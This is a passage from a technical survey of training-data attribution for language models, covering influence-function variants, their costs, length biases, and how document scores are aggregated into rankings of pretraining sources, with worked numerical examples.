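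Contrasts are especially useful for broad behaviours. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for the training text that makes a model toxic. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens of web text. For the query, they averaged the gradients of many toxic completions from a public benchmark, because too few of the model's own completions were toxic. They then scored every training document with EK-FAC, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 21%.

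Many of the top documents owed their scores to punctuation and words like "the", which have nothing to do with toxicity. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the average gradient of non-toxic completions from the query. They also switched from scoring whole documents to scoring individual tokens. A document's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, so its score is the sum of its tokens' scores. A single insult in a long, otherwise harmless article can be hard to detect from that sum, and removing the article also removes the harmless text.

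Picking the highest-scoring tokens did not work well on its own. The final method first ranks documents by how many of their tokens score above the 99th percentile and by the total score of those tokens. It then collects these tokens and their neighbours from the top documents, up to 2% of the corpus. During retraining, Coalson and colleagues penalised the model for predicting the selected tokens. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts fell from 59% to 6.5%, while perplexity rose from 18.7 to 22.2. Replacing the documents that a toxicity classifier flagged reduced the share only to 36%. Penalising a token is a stronger intervention than deleting it, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the new scores.

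Some behaviours have no reference completion. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for these cases, which is built into the attribution library of the same name. The user samples several completions of a prompt and has another language model grade how strongly each one shows the behaviour. The library then weights each completion's gradient by its grade minus the group's average. Completions with above-average grades count positively and those with below-average grades count negatively, so the query is again a contrast. Any errors in the grading carry over into the ranking.

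### A concept as the query

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the completion with a direction inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents a text as lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". Write v for such a direction and a(x) for one layer's activations on a test input x. The dot product v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is present, and its gradient takes the place of the query gradient:

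concept score of z = −∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

With the minus sign, a positive score still means support, because a supporting document raises the activation, whereas it lowers the loss. Kowal and colleagues argue that a ranking based on a single completion favours documents that share its wording. For one violent answer that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, standard influence functions gave the most weight to training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence gave the most weight to examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

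Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four fine-tuning datasets: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong solutions to maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. Fine-tuning on such narrow data can make a model misbehave on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ranked the examples, and retrained without those at the top. A language model then graded the answers for traits such as evil on a scale from 0 to 100. Filtering with Concept Influence worked better than filtering with standard influence functions on all four datasets. Retraining on only the top-ranked examples strengthened the traits. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on only the most influential examples.

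They also derived two cheaper scores by dropping terms from the formula. These are the times for 1,000 examples, not counting the work of estimating and inverting the curvature:

| Method | What it measures | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | The example's activation along v | 57 |
| Projection Difference | The same, minus the activation for the model's own answer | 142 |
| Influence function | Effect on the loss of a completion | 1,161 |
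| Concept Influence | Effect on the activation along v | 1,170 |

The scores that need little compute did well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test prompts, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. Vector Filter did best on OpenAssistant, a set of real conversations, 2–3% of them toxic. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked safest matched the instruction-following score from training on all of them, and lowered the evil score from about 2.3 to 0.8. Concept Influence did about as well as standard influence functions on very small subsets and better on larger ones.

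None of these experiments used a pretraining corpus. The method also needs a direction that represents the concept. It suits questions about traits better than questions about single facts, for which a fixed completion is already precise.

### Base model or instruction-tuned model

Most people use models that have been further trained to follow instructions, but the pretraining corpus was used to train the earlier base model. Ruis and colleagues used the base model to compute the document gradients and the curvature, and the instruction-tuned model to generate the completions and compute the query gradients. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, did the same with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, because the instruction-tuned version handles the format of benchmark questions more reliably.

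Multiplying gradients from two different checkpoints requires an assumption: that a small shift in the base model's parameters passes through fine-tuning unchanged. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, derive a formula without it. They treat fine-tuning as minimising

F(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_base‖²

where F is the fine-tuning loss and the second term penalises moving away from the base parameters. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to θ_base shows that a shift in the base parameters reaches the fine-tuned model multiplied by

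α (H_F + αI)⁻¹

Here H_F is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss and I is the identity matrix. Ruis and colleagues assume that the whole factor is the identity, which is accurate only if H_F is small compared with α.

The assumption can change a ranking. In the two-parameter example, document A scored 0.5 and document B scored 2. If the fine-tuning loss is flat along the first parameter and has a curvature of 9 along the second, with α = 1, A's score stays at 0.5, but B's is multiplied by 1/(9 + 1) and falls to 0.2. B drops below A because the fine-tuning data largely determine the second parameter, leaving little of B's effect on it.

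Bao and colleagues' formula did better than the one-stage version on their fact-tracing test. Their formula requires a second set of EK-FAC matrices, computed from the fine-tuning data, and a value for α, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't provide.

The split also ignores the fine-tuning documents. The run will return a ranked list of pretraining documents even if the model learned a habit during fine-tuning. Ruis and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly strengthens abilities the model already has, which is more plausible for arithmetic than for tone or refusals. Where possible, computing both gradients on the base model is safer, with prompts it can continue as ordinary text, such as Chang and colleagues' "Cadillac was formed in the city of".

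### Which documents to score

Grosse and colleagues chose candidate documents for each query with TF-IDF, a word-overlap filter that, like BM25, gives more weight to rare words. Bao and colleagues instead compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. In both cases the influence function ranks only documents that already resemble the query, so the results can't show that influential documents resemble their queries.

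A filter can also miss influential documents. When Chang and colleagues searched their whole corpus, 38% of the top-ranked passages contained no part of the answer's name. Ruis and colleagues often found answers to their factual questions in documents written in other languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, which a word filter might have missed.

A random sample avoids this bias. Ruis and colleagues drew six examples from every pretraining batch, which gave them 5 million documents of 512 tokens each. But a sample of this size can easily miss rare text. Its 2.5 billion tokens would be 0.04% of the Olmo 3 mix, so if 100 passages in that mix stated a fact, the sample would have about a 4% chance of including any of them. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their models might have learned to reason from documents too rare to appear in the sample. They consider this unlikely, partly because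 the sample contained answers to many of the reasoning steps and these documents did not rank highly. Adding the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, as Sindlinger and colleagues did, solves the problem for known facts, but it again selects text by the words it contains.

Matlin and colleagues wanted to compare groups of documents, and a random sample would have included too few from the small groups. They instead took up to 10,000 documents from each of 576 groups, which gave 5.68 million, the same number as in *Capabilibara*. The sample therefore doesn't have the same proportions as the corpus. Ten thousand documents might be half of one group and a thousandth of another, so the sampled scores give the groups' totals only after each group is scaled back to its real size. The classifier that defined the groups was designed for web pages, so code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia,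 about 13% of the unique documents, had no group and were left out.

To score the whole corpus, Chang and colleagues had to discard some detail. Memory limits led them to compress each gradient to 65,536 numbers, although their tests suggested that the 8-billion-parameter model would have benefited from more. Storing gradients of that size for every document in the Olmo 3 mix would take about a petabyte.

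A full search is also much harder than a search among a few candidates. TRAK scored 0.401 at picking out the right sentences from among 300 distractors per query, but 0.001 at finding them among 19.6 million. Good results on a small set of candidates are therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work on a full corpus.

### Cost and software

| Study | Model parameters | Documents scored | Queries | Reported burden |
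|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Up to 52 billion | Part of the corpus | Fewer than 100 | A full pass would cost as much as pretraining |
| Ruis and colleagues | 7 and 35 billion | 5 million | 80, plus 20 controls | The same, and memory for only about 80 query gradients |
| Chang and colleagues | 8 billion | 365 million | 5,415 | 87 terabytes of stored gradients |

Ruis and colleagues had to estimate about 320 billion numbers for the curvature of their larger model, but computing the document gradients still took most of the time. They compressed the query gradients to fit them in memory. On a small test model, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.96 with scores computed without compression. A further shortcut in the curvature calculation, which they used for the larger model, lowered the correlation to 0.93.

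Coalson and colleagues give the clearest figures for processing time. Scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one Nvidia H100. At that rate, the Olmo 3 mix would take about 860,000 hours, or $1.7 million at $2 an hour. Batching the gradients and using lower numerical precision made the run about 2.5 times faster. Using Pythia-160M as a stand-in for the larger model reduced the time to 7.5 hours per billion tokens, which would lower the cost for the Olmo 3 mix to about $90,000.

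The stand-in worked well for toxicity. Changing the model that computed the scores changed the retrained models' toxicity by at most 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using a stand-in is riskier for facts, since a small model may not have learned them. Chang and colleagues' smallest model answered 16.3% of their factual questions correctly, and their largest answered 32.4%.

Bergson can either store the document gradients for later queries, as TrackStar does, or discard each one after scoring it, as Grosse and colleagues did. Discarding the document gradients takes little storage and doesn't require compressing them. Quirke and colleagues used a single machine with eight A100 GPUs to run plain gradient similarity on models with up to 72 billion parameters and EK-FAC on models with up to 14 billion.

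*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer library that ran both methods on a 110-billion-parameter model with four H200 GPUs. On average it was 3.2 times as fast as the best alternative. Part of the saving comes from how it stores gradients. For each layer, it can keep either the full gradient matrix or each token's inputs and output gradients, which are enough to reconstruct the matrix exactly. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the second form is smaller for texts of up to 3,276 tokens. The library also compresses the curvature matrices, which Bergson keeps at full size. The speed tests scored only 512 sequences per run, so they show that such models fit in memory, but not how much compute it would take to rank a corpus with them.

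The methods that scale best tend to be less accurate. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, then retrained it 400 times to check how well the summed scores predicted the results. The average rank correlations over 50 queries were:

| Method | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 |

They recommend using whichever feasible method is closest to MAGIC. For a finished pretraining run with thousands of queries, that will often be EK-FAC or TrackStar.

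### Long documents and large gradients

A document's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so a long document can get a high score from many small contributions. One remedy is to average over the tokens instead. Another is to scale every gradient to length 1, as TrackStar does.

The example below compares three documents on the query about Warsaw. The first is a 20-token sentence that states the fact, and each of its tokens contributes 0.05. The second is a 2,000-token page that contains the same sentence among unrelated text, which contributes nothing. The third is a 2,000-token list of hotels whose tokens contribute 0.001 each. Assume that every token gradient has length 1 and that they are all perpendicular to each other, so that a document with T tokens has a gradient of length √T:

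| Document | Sum | Average per token | Scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Page with the same sentence | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| List of hotels | 2 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

The sum ranks the hotels first. Scaling to length 1 and averaging both rank the sentence first, but they rank the page below the hotels, even though the page teaches the fact as well as the sentence does. The sentence and the page tie under the sum, whereas the sentence scores ten times as high as the page under scaling and a hundred times as high under averaging. Scaling therefore favours very short texts compared with the sum, but less than averaging does.

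Experiments confirm both length biases. In Chang and colleagues' search of the whole corpus, unscaled sums often brought up long, irrelevant passages. *LESS* (2024), which presents a method for choosing fine-tuning data, started from averages and reports that longer examples had smaller gradients. The raw scores therefore strongly favoured short examples, and the selected data gave markedly worse results. *LESS* also switched to gradients of length 1.

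Scaling made a large difference in Chang and colleagues' tests. In the search of Wikipedia sentences, it raised the average reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.266, and adding a correction for curvature raised it only to 0.290. In the whole corpus, where passages run to 2,048 tokens, scaling raised it from 0.003 to 0.252. Scaling also helped to find passages that affected the model, as one training step on a top-ranked passage raised the probability of the right answer by 1.95% on average, compared with 0.04% without scaling. Chang and colleagues found this surprising, because scaling is meant to favour passages with a specific effect over those with a large one. They conclude that scaling mainly removes noise.

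Some long documents still rank highly. For the prompt "Présent is in the following language" and the model's wrong answer, "English", TrackStar's third result repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages" over and over. The gradients of repeated copies of a sentence all point the same way, so after scaling, a hundred copies score the same as one. An ordinary page of that length that contains the sentence once scores much less, because the gradients of its unrelated text point in other directions.

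Gradient size also depends on how well the model predicts a document. Text that the model predicts poorly, such as garbled characters or a rare language, tends to have a large gradient, and text it has memorised has a very small one. Scaling gradients to the same size removes this difference. This can raise the rank of a page from which the model learned a fact early in training, but it can also magnify a gradient that is mostly noise.

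Ruis and colleagues avoided most of the length problem by cutting every document to 512 tokens. They used unscaled scores to measure how much the models relied on each document, and divided by gradient length only when they wanted to read the top documents. They also divided each query's scores by the total loss on its completion to make long and short completions comparable. Dividing by the loss doesn't change the order of documents for a single query, but it does affect averages over queries.

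The unscaled sum is closest to the leave-one-out effect, since a model trains on every token of a long document and may learn more from it. Scaled gradients are better for finding particular documents to read. When comparing sources, the choice between scaled and unscaled gradients can favour some kinds of text over others. Academic PDFs in the Olmo 3 mix average about 9,600 tokens and code files about 780. Under the assumptions of the table above, scaling would dilute a relevant sentence 3.5 times as much in a typical PDF as in a typical code file.

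## From document scores to a ranking of sources

A scoring run gives one score for each pair of a document and a query. The study behind *Capabilibara* had 5.68 million documents and 17,267 benchmark questions, or about 98 billion pairs. Nobody can read that many scores, and reading only the highest ones often doesn't help much. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, looked for documents that ranked highly on several tests of social and moral understanding. The document that ranked highly on the most tests was, according to their classifiers, an adult-content tutorial.

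Single scores are also noisy. Compression and the approximate curvature both add errors, which may well be larger than the true effect for most documents. Averaging reduces these errors if they are independent across documents. Suppose the errors have a typical size of 1 and the documents in a group have a true average effect of 0.05. We can learn almost nothing about the group from one score, but the average of 10,000 scores has a typical error of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, a fifth of the effect. Averaging does not reduce errors that the documents share. If a method overrates short texts, the average score of 10,000 short texts will also be too high.

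### The combination rules

Write s(z, q) for the influence score of document z on query q, and m for the number of queries. A source group has n scored documents, out of N in all groups together. These are the usual ways to combine the scores:

| Figure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over queries | s̄(z) = sum of s(z, q) over all queries / m | How much does this document support the behaviour in general? |
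| Group mean | M = sum of s̄(z) over the group / n | How much does a typical document in the group support it? |
| Group total | T = sum of s̄(z) over the group = n × M | How much do the group's documents support it together, if their effects add up? |
| Top-k share | S = number of the group's documents in the top k / k | Where do the most influential documents come from? |
| Enrichment ratio | E = S / (n / N) | Are the group's documents more common at the top than in the whole set? |
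| Standardised score | Z = (M − average of M over all groups) / standard deviation of M | How unusual is the group's mean compared with the other groups? |

The rules can disagree even in a tiny example. Here an encyclopedia has two scored documents and a forum has eight:

| Group | Scores | Mean | Total | Share of top 4 | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 5, 3 | 4 | 8 | 50% | 2.5 |
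| Forum | 9, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0, −2, −3 | 1.5 | 12 | 50% | 0.63 |

The encyclopedia has the higher mean, the forum has the higher total, and they have equal shares of the top four documents. The ranking also depends on k. With k = 3, the forum has two of the top three documents and therefore the larger share, but the encyclopedia still has the higher enrichment ratio. With k = 1, the forum has both the larger share and the higher enrichment ratio.

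A developer choosing which source to take one more page from should compare the two sources' mean scores. The total is a better measure of what the existing pages contributed, though it would still understate what the five pages about Warsaw added. Totals of TrackStar scores are even harder to interpret, because those scores don't measure the size of an effect.

The enrichment ratio also depends on whether a group's size is measured in documents or tokens. If academic PDFs supplied 5% of the top documents for Olmo 3, their enrichment ratio would be 2.3 relative to their share of the documents (about 2%) and 0.37 relative to their share of the tokens (13.6%). PDFs would therefore seem unusually influential by document count but less influential than average by token count.

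Standardised scores allow comparison between benchmarks whose raw scores have different scales, but they lose the raw scores' zero point. Three groups with means of 1, 2 and 3 have standardised scores of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The group with the negative score still supports the behaviour, but less than the others do. A group's total is its raw mean multiplied by its size, so it can't be calculated from the standardised score and size alone.

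### What cancels

The forum's total of 12 is 17 points of support minus 5 points of opposition. In larger groups, support and opposition can cancel completely. For the query about Warsaw, a history website's pages on modern Poland might add up to +50, and its pages on the centuries when Kraków was the capital to −50. The site's total would then be zero, the same as for a gardening site whose pages all score zero. Zero may be correct as an estimate of how much this one answer would change without the history site, but it is clearly wrong as a measure of how much the model learned from the site.

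One remedy is to add up the positive and negative scores separately, but then the noise no longer cancels out. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant documents score +1 or −1 at random. Their total will typically be about 32 above or below zero, while their positive scores alone will add up to about 500. A large group of irrelevant documents would therefore appear to have a large positive influence.

Scores also cancel across queries. A document that scores +2 on one question and −2 on another has a mean of zero. Averaging is popular partly because it saves so much work. The influence score is a dot product, so

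mean of ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ) over queries = (mean of ∇L(q, θ))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

and a program can average the query gradients first and score each document once. For one of their benchmarks, Matlin and colleagues needed a single dot product per document instead of 10,000. With TrackStar, the result depends on whether the program scales the query gradients before or after averaging them. If it averages first, queries with large gradients count for more, and these are often the questions the model answers badly.

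Averaging the gradients keeps what the questions have in common and partly cancels what is specific to each one. All the questions in a benchmark share a format, so a document might get a high mean score because it helps the model with multiple-choice questions in general. TrackStar's mixed curvature matrix should suppress some of this effect. A document that helps a little with every question can also get the same mean score as one that helps a lot with a single question.

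### Social and scientific reasoning in Olmo 3

Matlin and colleagues applied these rules to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They divided documents into 576 groups, called bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, such as Health × Tutorial. The bins hold 1.10 billion of the 1.26 billion unique documents in the pretraining mix. Only seventeen bins had fewer than the 10,000 documents to be sampled from each, and the smallest had 436.

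They scored this sample with TrackStar for four benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two benchmarks are parts of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. One part tests knowledge of the social sciences, and the other tests knowledge of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). This two-by-two design can separate the effect of the subject from that of the type of question. For each benchmark, they took the mean score of every bin and standardised the 576 means.

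The table gives the standardised scores from the first version of the paper, published in June 2026, and from Matlin and colleagues' project page. The score of a format is the average over its 24 bins:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Highest formats | Lowest format | Literature × Customer Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social reasoning | 10,000 | Customer Support +1.07, Documentation +0.44 | News Article −0.62 | +16.00 |
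| MMLU Social Sciences | Social knowledge | 3,077 | Documentation +2.40, Academic Writing +1.10 | News Article −1.02 | −7.31 |
| ARC-Challenge | Scientific reasoning | 1,172 | Documentation +1.97, Academic Writing +0.66 | Comment Section −0.68 | −1.92 |
| MMLU STEM | Scientific knowledge | 3,018 | Documentation +2.29, Legal Notices +1.24 | News Article −0.75 | −5.75 |

Documentation (a format that includes technical manuals and source code) and academic writing gave the most support to scientific reasoning. The highest bin for ARC-Challenge was Industrial × Documentation, but it also came first for both parts of MMLU and second for SocialIQA, so its rank is weak evidence about scientific reasoning in particular. Half of the top 20 bins for SocialIQA were conversational or personal writing, such as questions and answers about social life, and the other half were manuals, tables and similar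 text.

To find what distinguishes social from scientific reasoning, Matlin and colleagues subtracted each topic's score for ARC-Challenge from its score for SocialIQA. Literature leaned most towards social reasoning (+0.91), followed by Education & Jobs (+0.48) and Sports & Fitness (+0.41). Surprisingly, Travel leaned most towards scientific reasoning (−0.67), followed by Science & Technology (−0.66) and Software Development (−0.56). The largest difference between the two knowledge benchmarks was smaller (0.63), and the researchers concluded that social and scientific text play more distinct roles in reasoning than in knowledge.

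Much of this depends on one bin, Literature × Customer Support, which has a standardised score of 16 on SocialIQA. The squares of the 576 standardised scores add up to 576, so this bin contributes 16² = 256, or 44% of all the variation between bins on that benchmark. It adds 16/24 = 0.67 to the SocialIQA score of each of its two categories, the Literature topic and the Customer Support format. If we leave it out and keep the other scores unchanged, Customer Support falls from +1.07 to +0.42, just below Documentation, and Literature's lean towards social reasoning falls from 0.91 to 0.17. The largest difference between the reasoning benchmarks would then be the 0.67 for Travel, hardly more than the 0.63 for knowledge.

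The bin is also odd. It has about 34,000 documents in the whole corpus, and those in the sample average 245 words. Matlin and colleagues describe them as dialogue-rich questions and answers from book clubs, whereas the classifiers define customer support as troubleshooting guides. On a set of test pages, the topic classifier was right 93.5% of the time and the format classifier 91.8%. That accuracy is good enough for a large bin, but misfiled pages can make up much of a tiny one. If the classifiers misfiled just one page in 32,000 into this bin, that would account for all of its documents.

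On six further tests, mostly of social and moral understanding, Literature × Customer Support again had only positive scores, averaging +4.7. History & Geography × Customer Support, another small bin of short texts, had only negative scores, averaging −9.3. It's hard to see why customer support text should help when it's about literature but hurt when it's about history. The documents in each bin may be so similar that the errors in their scores don't average out.

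Matlin and colleagues compared whole profiles to check whether one bin was responsible for the result. SocialIQA's 576 scores correlated at 0.22 with those for ARC-Challenge, 0.09 with MMLU STEM and 0.06 with MMLU Social Sciences, while the other three benchmarks correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with each other. But recalculating from the published scores without the extreme bin raises all three of SocialIQA's correlations to between 0.34 and 0.38. SocialIQA's profile still differs from the others, but by less.

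They measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, drawing 576 bins at random with replacement from the original 576, recalculating the correlations, and repeating this 10,000 times. Resampling documents instead would have made almost any difference look significant, because each bin contains so many. The average correlation among the other three benchmarks was 0.52 higher than their average correlation with SocialIQA, with a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.76. The estimate of 0.52 doesn't fit the range of 0.76 to 0.86 for correlations among the three, which would make the gap at least 0.63, but it does fit the range of 0.53 to 0.86 that appears in two captions of the first version.

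For single topics and formats, the researchers resampled the 24 bins behind each average. SocialIQA's score for Documentation was 1.76 below the average of the other benchmarks, with an interval of 1.27 to 2.31. Its score for Literature was 1.09 above the average, but the interval ran from 0.01 to 2.94. Such a wide interval is expected when the result depends on how often the extreme bin is drawn.

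They also averaged separately over the questions the model got right and those it got wrong. For SocialIQA, Literature × Customer Support had a standardised score of +17.6 on the correct answers and +4.5 on the wrong ones. For ARC-Challenge, the scores were −0.8 and −6.8. Averaging over all the questions hides these differences.

The revised version of August 2026, published at the COLM conference, repeats the study on two other open models, Comma v0.1 and DCLM-Baseline, each with its own pretraining corpus. The first version had left this to a separate paper. Matlin and colleagues now report that the map of supporting regions differs between these models and corpora, although unlearning highly ranked data gave similar results on all three models. The table above therefore describes one model and its data, and we shouldn't expect book clubs to matter as much for other models or corpora. SocialIQA's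 highest correlation with another benchmark fell from 0.22 to 0.21. The scores of single documents, which the first version withheld, can now be downloaded from the *Capabilibara* page.

### What equal sampling buys and what it hides

Matlin and colleagues averaged the estimates within each bin. The Allen Institute for AI's plain-language account of the study, *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace* (2026), instead describes the method as adding up the estimates across the data. The difference matters because the bins vary so much in size. The largest, Science & Technology × Academic Writing, has 44.4 million documents, more than 100,000 times as many as the smallest, and 14.4% of all the tokens.

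Equal sampling makes it possible to measure the small bins. A sample of the same total size, drawn in proportion to the corpus, would have included about 230,000 documents from the largest bin but only 176 from Literature × Customer Support, making the typical error of the latter's mean about 7.5 times as large. The smallest bin would have had two or three documents, and 426 of the 576 bins would have had fewer than 10,000 documents. Equal samples are the sensible choice for comparing how well different kinds of text support an ability per document.

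Within such a sample, the group mean and the group total rank the bins in nearly the same order, because almost all bins have the same number of sampled documents. The top-k share and the enrichment ratio agree with each other for the same reason. But the sample totals are not corpus totals, because the 10,000 documents sampled from a bin are 29% of Literature × Customer Support and 0.02% of the largest bin.

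Science & Technology × Documentation ranked eighth for SocialIQA. It has 2.47 million documents, 73 times as many as Literature × Customer Support, so its total would be larger even if its average raw score were only 1.4% as high. Conversations about books had the strongest effect per document on Olmo 3's social reasoning, but when Matlin and colleagues weighted the bins by their number of tokens, technical text and tutorials made the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA. Ai2 warns against turning the results into a simple recipe such as adding more literature.

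Equal sampling also hides repetition. The mix has 3.87 billion entries for 1.26 billion unique documents, so the model saw each document about three times on average, though not all of them equally often. To estimate what a bin contributed in total, one would have to multiply three numbers:

bin total ≈ unique documents in the bin × average exposures × mean raw score

This assumes that every exposure counts equally and that the effects are additive. The published bin scores correspond only to the last factor, and they are standardised. The document scores are now public, so others can calculate the raw means and combine them with counts from the corpus.

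## How the size of a source group distorts averages and totals

The size of a source group can bias its rank in either direction. The benchmark here is the group removal effect, which is how much the model's behaviour would change if its developers left the whole group out of training. When a large source has many documents that teach the same thing, group means and group totals can both rank it below a small source whose removal would matter less. Means can also wrongly favour the large source, for example when a sample misses the few important documents in the small one, or when most of the queries suit the large one.

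### A model with two groups

Take a corpus in which each source group teaches the model one thing that no other group teaches. A group makes up a share p of the corpus and affects only its own parameter, θ. Each of its documents has the loss ½(θ − 1)², so training on it pulls θ from 0 towards 1. The developers also use weight decay, a penalty that pulls every parameter back towards 0. With a weight decay of 0.01, the part of the training loss that involves θ is

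½ p (θ − 1)² + ½ × 0.01 × θ²

The documents contribute a curvature of p and the weight decay adds 0.01. Setting the gradient to zero gives θ = p / (p + 0.01). Now compare a group with 9% of the corpus and one with 1%, using a query whose loss falls by 1 whenever either group's parameter rises by 1:

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the corpus, p | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Parameter after training | 0.9 | 0.5 |
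| Gradient of one document, θ − 1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Curvature, p + 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Score per document | 1 | 25 |
| Group total | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Group removal effect | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Without its group, a parameter would stay at 0, so the removal effect is the trained value. The influence formula multiplies the query gradient (−1) by the document gradient and divides by the curvature, which gives 0.1/0.1 = 1 for the large group and 0.5/0.02 = 25 for the small one. These scores leave out the factor 1/N, as before, so each is the estimated effect of one document times the size of the corpus. The totals in the table include that factor, so each total is the score times the group's share.

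The small group ranks first by both mean and total, but the large group ranks first by removal. The totals are also too low, by a factor of 10 for the large group and 2 for the small one.

This happens because the documents in a large group can replace one another. If the developers left out half of the large group, its parameter would fall only from 0.90 to 0.82, because the other half would keep it high. Leaving out the second half as well would lower it from 0.82 to 0. An influence score describes the effect of removing one document while all the others remain, and the total multiplies that small effect by the number of documents. Removing the whole group would also remove the curvature it contributed, so the curvature for its parameter would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, but the influence formula divides by 0.1 throughout.

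Writing w for the weight decay, the three quantities are:

score per document = w / (p + w)²

group total = p w / (p + w)²

group removal effect = p / (p + w)

The score per document falls as the group grows, so in this model the mean always ranks the smaller group first. The total rises with size until p = w and then falls. For two groups with shares p₁ and p₂, the total gives the wrong order whenever p₁ × p₂ is greater than w². Here the product is 0.0009 and w² is 0.0001, so the order is wrong. If the weight decay w were 0.1, the totals would be 0.25 for the large group and 0.08 for the small one, the same order as their removal effects of 0.47 and 0.09. The total therefore misranks groups when they have much more data than the model needs to learn their content.

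The scores are still a good guide to which source to take one more document from. In this example, a document from the small group would have 25 times the effect of one from the large group. The small group's documents also have a larger average effect over the whole group, since dividing each group's removal effect by its share gives 50 for the small group and 10 for the large one. The mean is misleading only if it is read as the source's contribution.

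Sources can also substitute for each other. Suppose both groups pull the same parameter towards 1, as two newspapers might when they report the same events. The parameter then ends at 0.1/0.11 = 0.91. Every document has the same score, 0.83, so the groups have equal means, and their totals have the same 9 to 1 ratio as their shares. But leaving out the large group would lower the parameter by 0.41, and leaving out the small one would lower it by only 0.009, a ratio of 45 to 1. Leaving out both would lower it by 0.91, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. So even exact removal effects don't determine how to divide credit, or a payment, between sources that overlap.

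### How a mean can favour the large source

In many sources, only a few documents matter to a given query. Suppose that in two sources, one large and one small, 1 document in 1,000 scores 1,000 and the rest score 0, so both have a true mean of 1. A sample of 100 documents from the small source contains none of the important ones in 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% of draws, so its mean is usually 0. A sample of 10,000 from the large source contains about ten of them, and its mean is usually between 0.7 and 1.3. The large source therefore ranks higher in about 90% of draws, though the two are equally useful.

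In the remaining 10% of draws, the small source has a mean of at least 10 and ranks far above the large one. With ten such small sources, the chance that at least one of them does so is 63%. Sampling error therefore pushes most small sources down the list but often puts one at the top.

Repetition can have a similar effect. Suppose a page from a small, carefully edited source scores 2 per exposure and the model saw it five times, while a page from a large web source scores 3 and the model saw it once. After analysts remove duplicates, each page counts once, and the web page leads 3 to 2. If every exposure counted equally, the edited page would contribute 10 and the web page 3. The edited page's true contribution is probably lower than 10, because repeated exposures are partly redundant, but it only needs to exceed 3 to reverse the order. Developers tend to repeat the sources they consider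 best, so de-duplication lowers those sources' totals the most.

The mix of queries also affects which source ranks higher. Suppose that, out of 100 queries, the large source scores 1 on 90 and 0 on the other 10, while the small source scores 5 on those 10 and 0 on the rest. The large source then averages 0.9 and the small one 0.5. If the two kinds of query had equal weight, the averages would be 0.5 and 2.5. The small source leads once its kind of query makes up more than a sixth of the set. A benchmark with mostly general questions will therefore tend to favour general sources, even if a specialist source scores far higher on its own subject.

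Strong damping can also raise the large source in the ranking, because it reduces the extra weight the influence formula gives to rare directions. In the two-group model, very strong damping reduces the small group's score per document from 25 times the large group's to 5 times. It can reverse the order if the query depends more on what the large group teaches. If the query were ten times as sensitive to the large group's parameter, the scores without damping would be 10 for the large group and 25 for the small one. With damping of 0.1, they would be 5 and 4.2. The reversed order would mislead a developer who wants to know where one more document would help most, though it would happen to match the order of the removal effects, which would be 9 for the large group and 0.5 for the small one.

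Compression that keeps only the directions with the most curvature can distort scores more than damping does. If it kept one direction in the two-group model, it would keep the large group's, and the small group would score 0 even though its removal effect is 0.5. Random compression, as in TrackStar, loses detail in all directions rather than only in the rare ones.

Counts of top-ranked documents favour large groups. If scores have nothing to do with the source, the top 100 documents will on average include nine from a group with 9% of the corpus and one from a group with 1%. The enrichment ratio corrects for this by dividing a group's share of the top documents by its share of the corpus, but it is very noisy for small groups. The 1% group has a 37% chance of having no document in the top 100, which gives a ratio of 0, and a 26% chance of having two or more, which gives a ratio of at least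 2. For the 9% group, the ratio usually falls between 0.7 and 1.3.

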